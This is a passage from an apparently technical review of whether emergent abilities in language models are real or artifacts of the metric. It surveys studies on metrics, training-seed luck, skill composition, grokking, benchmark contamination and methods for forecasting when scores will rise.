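If jumps come from the metric, they should cluster under particular metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated breakthroughness across BIG-bench and found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. They also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand. Those abilities appeared under only four metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under two, exact match and the multiple-choice grade.

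Berti and colleagues dispute the criterion behind the first count. They say it treats a result as emergent only if breakthroughness exceeds 100, meaning the typical step is less than a hundredth of the whole range. They would also accept values between 20 and 100, and they give the series 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% as an obvious jump that the criterion misses. However, that series has a breakthroughness of 8.5, so it would also miss their own cut-off of 20. Their objection is still reasonable, because a cut-off of 100 selects curves that are almost perfectly flat before the jump. But it does not affect the count from the hand-labelled list, which uses no cut-off.

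The 92% figure would also be much more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use exact match or the multiple-choice grade. If most tasks use them, then most emergent tasks would fall under those two metrics whatever the cause.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few curves will look sudden by chance. They estimate around a million combinations, though those figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still large enough to support the warning.

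The kinds of task that show jumps give mixed support to the p^L explanation. Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks by keyword and found no clear trend. Analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the largest shares of emergent tasks, while arithmetic and mathematics had fairly small shares. If long chains of tokens were the main cause, mathematics should be near the top. But on many of the multi-step tasks, no model yet scored above chance, which is the result a long answer and a low p would produce. Most keywords had fewer than twenty tasks, so none of this is strong evidence.

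Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear all at once. The same happened with networks that classify handwritten characters when the researchers gave credit only for getting every image in a group right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models have that cause.

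### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation. For six emergent BIG-bench tasks, they checked LaMDA's loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among models whose scores were at chance. So both sides agree that the models were improving before their scores rose. On the tasks that require a written answer, though, the loss also began to improve faster at the model size where the score jumped.

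Wei and colleagues also tried metrics that give partial credit on three tasks, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in the model's text with those in a reference text. The jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are also abrupt. BLEU, for example, multiplies together scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so a text with no matching four-word run can score zero even if everything in it is right. In simulations, both metrics drop sharply when the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. Partial credit is evidently not enough to make a metric smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues don't address BLEURT, another partial-credit metric under which Wei and colleagues saw jumps.

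Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence that the metric alone does not explain sudden jumps, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 English and Chinese datasets. When they plotted scores against pre-training loss, models of all three sizes fell on the same curve. Scores rose from the start on eight datasets, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

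For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The turn at about 2.2 was still there.

They also tried the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, where lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but they argue that this early improvement means little. A model that always gives 100% to option A has a Brier score of 1.5 on a four-choice test with evenly distributed answers. A model that always gives 25% to each option scores 0.75. The second is less overconfident, but neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 would show that a model can tell right options from wrong ones.

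Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on a handful of BIG-bench tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published Brier scores are averages per option. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better on those tasks than it would have by assigning equal probability to every option, and the smaller models may have improved smoothly only because they became less confident in wrong answers.

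*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It compares 12 BIG-bench tasks with linear progress and 6 with breakthroughs, and plots results against perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8. For the larger models, the probabilities of the right and wrong options also began to diverge at that point. Until they diverge, a model can give the right answer a higher and higher probability without choosing it more often, because the probabilities of the wrong options rise too. Some metrics improve smoothly because they measure an easier skill than the one the benchmark tests.

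The results of Du and colleagues also have limits. They describe scores as climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so even with continuous metrics the scores stay flat for a long stretch and then start to rise, but they hardly jump. They tried continuous metrics only on the two exams with lettered options, where the rise may have begun because models learned to connect answers with letters, the skill that the 7-billion Chinchilla model lacked. GSM8K has no lettered options and its scores began to rise at about the same loss, which counts against this explanation, but Du and colleagues used only exact match there.

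### Different runs, different curves

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) question whether one curve per model family is enough to settle the matter. They trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. Scores rose steadily with size for some seeds and jumped for others.

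The most common result jumped abruptly at a certain size, but the share of runs that succeeded and the average score of those runs both rose mostly gradually. So a jump can be real for a particular model even though the odds of getting such a model change smoothly.

The two clusters were still visible when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, so they did not depend on exact match.

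They found something similar on MMLU with a 0.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%, below chance, because they did not produce a valid option. At 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more. Above 20%, all copies scored around or above chance. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss. Much of this pattern comes from learning the answer format, though, and resetting parts of a small model is a substitute that takes less compute than training a large one from scratch many times. Nobody knows how much this kind of luck affects frontier models, since developers can't afford to train them hundreds of times.

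The survey by Berti and colleagues describes work by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. However, pooling many model families can hide jumps, because if each family jumps at a different size, the average over all of them will rise gradually. The survey also covers an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed made-up biographies into web text and found that models began to memorise them abruptly beyond a certain model size. The change appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy, so at least some thresholds arise in training itself.

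### What should count as emergence?

Some of the disagreement is about the word. Wei and colleagues define emergence by model size. Du and colleagues replace size with pre-training loss, so an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In their notation, with scores adjusted so that guessing earns 0:

score = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

Here f rises as the loss falls, and η is the threshold. This definition better accounts for small models trained on a lot of text, which can reach the threshold before larger models trained on less. Developers could also use it for forecasting, since they can predict the loss fairly well. But they learn η only when some model crosses it, and the value 2.2 does not apply to models that use different training text or divide text into tokens differently.

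Others think that emergence shouldn't be judged from score curves. Berti and colleagues favour a proposal by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who would call an ability emergent only if researchers can find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains it. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise argues that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is, namely capabilities of a whole system that nobody can derive from its individual neurons. These definitions are reasonable and have a longer history in physics and philosophy, but they help little in working out when a benchmark will saturate, because an ability could be emergent in either sense and still arrive slowly.

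### An artifact can still come as a surprise

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that a jump in accuracy is poor evidence of a jump in the underlying performance, but they state that their paper does not rule out real emergent abilities. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer goes further, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". That claim is too strong, given the evidence from Du and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. The reports of emergence show that a large rise can soon follow chance-level scores, but they do not show that the rise was unpredictable for someone with access to other measurements.

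Jason Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine, that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Someone who uses a model to add 100 and 278 needs 378, and 376 is no use to them. Similarly, a program has to run and a proof has to be valid. Exact match may best reflect what people care about on such tasks, in which case the jump in usefulness is real even if p rose smoothly.

In the same article, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that the mirage paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show a sudden improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. A LessWrong commenter discussing the paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, is harsher, and writes an imaginary interview with an expert who admits that researchers picked their smooth metric out of thousands after seeing that it worked, and who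 knows of no one who wrote down predictions beforehand. The criticism is a little unfair to Schaeffer and colleagues, who derived the effects of metric, test size and answer length from a simple model and then checked them. But they made those predictions about models that already existed, after others had reported the jumps.

Averaging across questions can also hide changes in performance, independently of exact-match scoring. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions first got worse and then better, while performance on the easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat.

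A jump can be an artifact of the metric and still surprise people who watch only the headline score. On 100 problems that each require 10 correct tokens, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.2 and one that does so with probability 0.5 would both most likely score 0. If that probability rises by 0.1 a year for both, the second model will reach 35% in four years and the first in seven.

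The more steps a task has, the more chances a model has to fail. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds on 0.6% of tasks. At 99% it succeeds on 37%, and at 99.9% on 90%. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their scores should rise at lower per-step accuracy than this. But a score near zero on long tasks can still come from a model that gets nearly every step right, and detecting this requires scoring the individual steps.

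## What can make an ability arrive suddenly?

The choice of metric explains some sudden jumps, but not all. Researchers have found other mechanisms in training itself, mostly by studying small networks that they can train many times and examine in detail. New methods and leaked test questions can also raise scores abruptly over calendar time. Only some of these causes produce signs that evaluators could measure before the score rises.

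### Skills that have to work together

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied composition, the combining of separate skills, in a small image generator. Its pictures showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small. They trained it on four of the eight combinations and tested whether it could draw the other four. Classifiers estimated the probability that each attribute (shape, colour and size) was right, and the score was the product of the three probabilities.

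After about 20 passes through the training data, the model began to get the colour right in combinations that differed from a training example in one property. The small blue triangle differed from every training example in at least two properties, and the model suddenly began to produce it at about the 40th pass. The model could not reliably change the colour until late in training, and because the score was a product, one weak factor kept it low. An additive score for the same pictures rose much more smoothly.

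Okawa and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at each time step the model has a probability p of learning each skill it still lacks. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 5%, the formula gives:

| Time steps | Task needing 1 skill | Task needing 10 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 1% |
| 40 | 87% | 25% |
| 60 | 95% | 62% |
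| 80 | 98% | 85% |

The arithmetic is similar to that of exact-match scoring, with skills in place of tokens. The delay grows slowly with the number of skills. The probability reaches 50% after about 14 steps for one skill, 53 for ten and 97 for a hundred, so a benchmark that requires many more skills may not take much longer to solve. The formula optimistically assumes that the model learns each skill independently and never forgets one.

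*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) predicts that combined skills emerge gradually, although people sometimes cite it for the idea that they appear abruptly. Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions track its excess loss, the part of the loss that a perfect model would not have. Making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the excess loss. A model with reasonable competence at single skills will therefore be at least as competent at pairs of skills after a tenfold increase in scale, and at groups of four after another. Arora and Goyal call this "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives an abrupt transition by assuming that advanced skills develop from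 simpler ones and not directly from text. Whether a theory predicts a sudden arrival therefore depends heavily on how it defines a skill.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from real language models. It tracked 91 simple and composite tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. One composite task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", combines changing a word's form with capitalizing it. The composite task emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in 3. Tasks also emerged in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Checking the component skills is therefore a reasonable but not infallible way to judge how close a model is to learning a composite task.

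Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of held-out composite tasks from those of other tasks that the model represents internally in a similar way. The predictions explained roughly 70% to 80% of the variation. However, the method estimates a task's score at one point in training from other tasks' scores at that same point, so it does not forecast later scores. It also leaves out tasks whose scores barely changed, which an evaluator with a near-zero score would most like to know about. These were mostly tasks that involve reversing a word, and their scores usually stayed at zero.

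*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did find an early sign. Its prompts define endings for made-up words, such as one ending for "big" and another for "many". They then show three of the four possible combinations and ask for the fourth. A model that copies the closest example gets it wrong. The researchers blocked the model's access to different parts of the prompt to see which part controlled its answer.

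In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, control passed from the closest example to the actual question between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training. Accuracy on a four-choice version did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could not write the answer unaided until about 3.6 trillion. Among 16 other series of training checkpoints, the 11 in which the model never learned the task also never showed a sustained shift, an encouraging sign that the shift does not often give false alarms. But when Yang and colleagues trained a model directly on the task, the shift came at the same time as the rise in accuracy or after it, so the warning may disappear if developers start to train for the ability.

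### Grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the network used in language models to add numbers modulo 113, where numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training data contained 30% of all possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen sums climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

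Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into rotations at five particular frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. This gave them two measures to apply to earlier stages of training:

- Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output that use the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method gets better.
- Excluded loss removes those parts and tests the network on sums it has trained on, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

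Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary loss on unseen sums stayed flat. The network was building the general method during this period, but memorised answers still interfered with it. Performance improved suddenly when weight decay, a training rule that favours small parameters, removed the memorised answers.

Here the early trace is clear, but only in hindsight, because computing these measures required knowing the five frequencies, which came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes this procedure as typical. Nanda and colleagues also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

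*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gets closer to a real forecast. It studies induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by finding what came next the last time. Induction relies on a simpler component that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps, a median of 975 steps after the simpler component formed. A forecasting rule that Howe fixed in advance gave the right interval for all 10 runs with a wider network and for 9 of 10 runs in a different artificial language.

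Howe also tested whether the rule could fail. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful even without induction, the component formed in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. Also requiring early signs of copying behaviour removed these false alarms. The method works when researchers already know which components an ability depends on, but for most benchmarks nobody knows this.

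A more general approach is to train a simple classifier to identify the correct answer from a model's internal activity. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that this worked on all eight tasks it tested, at points in training when the model could not yet produce the answer. But the classifier is itself trained, so its success shows that the relevant information is present, not that the model is about to use it.

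Grokking may not contribute much to jumps on benchmarks. The classic grokking experiments go over a small dataset thousands of times, but Arora and Goyal note that large language models often see each text only once or a few times. Prolonged training also doesn't always lead to generalization. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), models trained for a long time reached about 98% on familiar kinds of sums but stayed at 0% on a held-out kind.

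### Luck in training

Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments showed that identical networks with different random seeds can split into those that have a skill and those that lack it. Their experiment on English grammar suggests why. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that all fit two different rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the first auxiliary. Both turn "the dog will bark" into "will the dog bark?", but for "the dog that can swim will bark" only the first rule gives a grammatical question.

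Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, because they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger networks had enough capacity to follow one rule consistently, but which rule each network learned depended on chance. A developer who trained one network of each size could see the score rise by 30 points or fall by 70 with the larger network.

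General training loss does not reveal this. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, it formed a single smooth cluster across seeds, even where the loss on exam questions was split. The early sign is in the share of runs that succeed. On the addition task, the first successful runs appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. If 10% of runs succeed at a given size, a developer needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success, which is affordable for small models but not for frontier ones.

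Bad luck affects the frontier score less than any single model's score, because the frontier score is the best result from all developers. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of training a model with the skill, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. So we should expect the frontier score to jump before the typical model's score does.

### Trends that cancel out

Wu and Lo attribute some flat scores to opposite trends on easy and hard questions, which offset each other. They tested 56 models and measured the probability each assigned to the correct option. One hard MMLU question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't" flow from and to. On average, small models assigned 29% to the option that would be correct without the negation and 18% to the correct one. A slightly better model may do worse, because it has learned the topic but still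 fails to account for the "doesn't". Only a much better model gets it right, so performance on such questions falls and then rises as models grow.

Wu and Lo compare the temporary dip on easy questions to double descent, a pattern in which larger networks first overfit their data and later stop doing so. Some of the dip may also come from how they sorted the questions. They counted a question as easy if small models favoured the correct option, but models near chance can do that for bad reasons. Larger models without those flaws would then seem to do worse.

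They built a forecasting method on this, called Slice-and-Sandwich. It works as follows:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty, using only models below the size at which the score jumps.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group and a quadratic to the hard group, with training compute on the horizontal axis.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy, using the relationship seen in the smaller models.

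On MMLU, this method predicted a steep rise that an ordinary sigmoid fit missed. But Wu and Lo chose where to cut off the data by looking at where the jump had happened, which a forecaster can't do. When they cut it off at about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs instead of 3.2 × 10^22, the version using a fifth-degree polynomial no longer predicted the rise on MMLU. Polynomials of higher degree also forecast badly.

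A larger worry is that the method could predict a jump on a task where none is coming, because a quadratic that opens upwards eventually rises whether or not the models improve. Wu and Lo did not test the method on tasks whose scores stayed low. Scores on their three comparison tasks improved steadily and did not show the opposing trends.

Luck can also produce a U shape. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that the average score fell over some size ranges as networks grew, because the larger networks succeeded less often. The average among successful runs kept rising.

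### New methods

New methods have probably caused the largest sudden jumps in ability over calendar time. One is step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate results before it answers. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more computation. The added text also gives it a place to keep partial results.

In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), models that had to apply two skills in a single call got less than 8% right on average, although they were good at each skill separately. When they applied one skill per call, average accuracy was between 88% and 100%. On a benchmark made of such tasks, a harness that splits the work could take a model from near zero to near the ceiling in a day. An evaluator could detect this possibility early by testing the steps separately.

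Starting with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, developers released reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts 47% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, it will do so 0.6% of the time. Two models that both score about zero can therefore respond very differently to the same training. Developers can partly get around this by starting with easier problems.

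Tools can raise scores even more abruptly. A model that cannot reliably add two 40-digit numbers may be able to write a one-line program that does, and its score will jump as soon as someone lets it run the program. The model must already have been able to write the program, so a trial with the tool would reveal that ability.

A new method can raise scores much sooner than an extrapolation predicts, as happened on OTIS Mock AIME. A straight line in log odds through the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 16% for January 2025, when the reasoning model o3-mini scored 77%. The line does not reach 77% until late 2026. More scores from before the change would not have improved the forecast much, although two points make a poor trend.

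Past scores alone can't always predict a sudden gain, for logical as well as statistical reasons. Two worlds could have identical benchmark scores up to today, yet next month researchers in only one of them might invent a training method that works. Any formula that uses only past scores must give both worlds the same forecast, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

Past scores reflect earlier inventions, so a long trend can account for new methods arriving at roughly the usual rate. A new benchmark with scores near zero has no such history, and forecasters can't tell from a general trend which benchmarks the next method will help. Research papers and small experiments are better evidence because they often show that a method works before anyone applies it to a frontier model. Developers see their own experiments first, so they should be able to forecast these jumps better than outsiders.

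### Leaked questions and targeted training

A score can also jump because test questions and their answers are in the training data. If a model has memorised a fraction f of the questions and would otherwise score s, its new score is f + (1 − f)s. A model that would otherwise score 2% but has memorised 30% of the questions will score about 31%.

The way designers publish a benchmark helps predict whether models will later memorise its answers, but a low early score does not. Answers are much more likely to leak into training data if they are public. Once the score has risen, evaluators can test for memorisation by writing new questions of the same kind and checking whether the model does worse on them. High scores on questions with faulty answer keys, as in parts of MMLU, are another sign of memorisation.

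Targeted training is harder to classify. A developer can produce thousands of practice tasks that resemble a benchmark without copying any of its questions, and the model may then really be able to do tasks of that kind. It is unclear how far the improvement extends. Yang and colleagues trained models on documents containing definitions of word endings followed by questions about them, and the models learned to combine the endings correctly. Training on exercises in following redefined labels, which seem closely related, improved performance on other tests with redefined labels but not on the word-ending tasks.

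Earlier scores can't be used to predict a sudden jump from targeted training, because the jump depends on a developer's decision to train for the benchmark. Outsiders can still judge how likely that decision is. A benchmark is an obvious target if companies quote it in their announcements and a program can generate and check its tasks. If the score on such a benchmark then jumps while scores on similar but less famous tests hardly move, the gain is probably narrow.

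## Can finer measurements give warning before the score moves?

Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in 10,000 at a benchmark's tasks, and its successor succeeds on one in 100. If each model attempts 100 tasks once each, both will probably solve either none or one, even though the success rate has risen a hundredfold. That rise is a gain of 4.6 in log odds, about as large as the later move from 1% to 50%. An evaluator who knew both rates would therefore have good reason to expect the score to rise steeply.

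By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts, or 300 per task, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the weaker model. Estimating the success rate to within about a third takes ten successes, or 100,000 attempts. At a cent per attempt, that costs an affordable $1,000. But *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At that price, even 30,000 attempts would cost $90 million to $150 million.

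### Sampling until something passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, made repeated sampling more efficient with a procedure called PassUntil. The model attempts a task repeatedly, with a program checking each answer, until it has passed r times, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Easy tasks need few attempts, which leaves more for hard ones. The researchers capped each task at about 100,000 attempts.

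The researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted a curve to the models of up to 1.5 billion and used it to forecast the largest. If the loss on each token of the answer falls towards zero as a power of model size N, the pass rate should follow

pass rate = e^(−cN^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. They fitted this both to the average pass rate and to each task separately.

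| Test | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast task by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and the other two tests come from BIG-bench. The first forecast, highlighted in the paper's abstract, missed by only 0.05% of the actual value. The other three task-by-task forecasts missed by about 3%, 2% and 19%. These are still good results for such tiny rates, but the forecasts covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because training text grew in proportion, took about 2.6 times the compute. No pass rate exceeded 6%, so the experiment doesn't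 show whether the curve stays accurate when pass rates rise steeply.

The estimate r/K is also biased upward when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and r is 1, the estimate averages about nine times the true rate, because a lucky early pass makes it very large. This bias shrinks as the rate rises, so it can distort a trend.

PassUntil failed on a group of eight BIG-bench tasks that ask models to follow deliberately odd patterns. On five of them, pass rates rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues also exclude multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes.

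OpenAI had already made a much longer forecast for GPT-4. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of smaller models' pass rates on HumanEval and extrapolated it across a thousandfold increase in compute. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI did not publish full details and acknowledged that it could not predict some other abilities.

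When scores are near zero, it may not be clear which of two models is better. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on part of Humanity's Last Exam, first by average success rate and then by the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.62 for k = 5 and 0.05 for k = 50. A model that occasionally solves many problems can rank above or below one that reliably solves a few, depending on the measure.

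### The probability of the right answer

Someone with access to a model's probabilities can read off how likely the right answer is without sampling. This probability is one of the smooth measures behind the argument that metrics create sudden jumps. It often improves steadily with compute, but using it to forecast the score is harder.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation:

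1. Take the log probability of the right answer, compared with everything else the model could write.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options.
4. Give one point if the right option has the largest share, and none otherwise.

For each question, the paper measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute within a family of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. The second step does not change rank correlations. After the third, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75, and the fourth reduced the share further. The paper found similar patterns on other benchmarks and in all five model families.

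The third step makes the score harder to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. Forecasting the right option's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

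Part of the drop in correlation at the fourth step follows mathematically from scoring answers as right or wrong. If only the largest fifth of models get a question right, its rank correlation with compute is at most about 0.69, even if performance never falls as compute increases. This doesn't explain the drop at the third step, where the measure is still continuous. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy also doesn't restore the lost correlation.

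Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily remove the problem, because shifts in probability between wrong options don't simply cancel out. A shift changes accuracy only if a wrong option overtakes the right answer or falls behind it. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question, but they did not test this, and the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude at any given probability for the right one.

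A trained neural network may predict scores better from the probabilities than a formula does. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a small network, NeuNeu, that uses the first 20% of a training run to predict benchmark scores for the rest. Its inputs are the early scores and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 pieces of ordinary text. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss.

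On MMLU, however, most of NeuNeu's advantage came from the early scores. Its average error was 2.0 points, and a version without the text probabilities had an error of 2.1. Always predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of only 3.9, so these models' scores did not vary much. The result is useful for developers who want to know how a run will end, but it is weak evidence that NeuNeu could predict whether a score would rise above chance.

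### Fine-tuning small models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it lets weaker models rise above chance, and that more examples bring the rise further forward. They describe the score by

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

where B is the floor, A is the slope, and E is the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise. They then fit E as a function of D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

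E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

They tested this on checkpoints (saved stages of training) of OpenLLaMA, an open model family. Using only the 3-billion-parameter version, they forecast the loss at which the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would start to score above chance. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later checkpoints to measure how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, models needed 4.3 times as much training compute to rise above chance as the method needed to forecast the rise. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

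If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a fourfold lead in compute gives about nine months' warning and a twofold lead gives less than five. Larger training budgets would shorten both. The warning is useful but short, and the method forecasts when the rise will start but not how steep it will be.

On a harder test, the programming benchmark APPS, three LLaMA 2 models scored between 0.04% and 0.16%. Snell and colleagues forecast that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, since the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion. Reaching the forecast size would lower the loss by about another 0.15. On this curve, an error of 0.1 in the loss, which the paper would count as a success, is therefore nearly a threefold error in model size.

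The method also needs fine-tuning data. The most useful sets often had a few hundred examples, more than many new benchmarks contain in total. MMLU has no formal training set, so the researchers fine-tuned on its test questions and evaluated on a separate set. They also chose four benchmarks on which larger OpenLLaMA models were known to improve, so the results don't show how often the method would predict a rise that never comes.

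### Scores on other benchmarks

Easier benchmarks can provide information about models that all score near zero on a hard one. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to standard test results for 77 open models from 21 families. This method finds the combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. The first combination, a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

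For a new test, they fit

log odds of the score = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

where the S values are a model's positions on the three combinations and the other letters are constants. Unlike a curve in training compute, this can pool model families that make very different use of the same compute. It also provides many more points near a jump than any one family does.

The method predicted how stronger models would do on several tasks that others had called emergent, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. It predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks using models weaker than GPT-3.5, and programming ability was the most important factor in that prediction. This is about one generation ahead. Ruan and colleagues also fixed their fitted formulas in advance so that later models could test them, which few papers in this area do.

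But the method relies on fitting the relationship between the standard tests and the new benchmark, and if every model scores exactly zero on the new benchmark, many different slopes fit equally well. Like a single capability number, the S values are also a poor guide to a benchmark that needs a skill the standard tests don't measure. Even a correct formula gives the capability at which scores will rise, but not when models will reach it.

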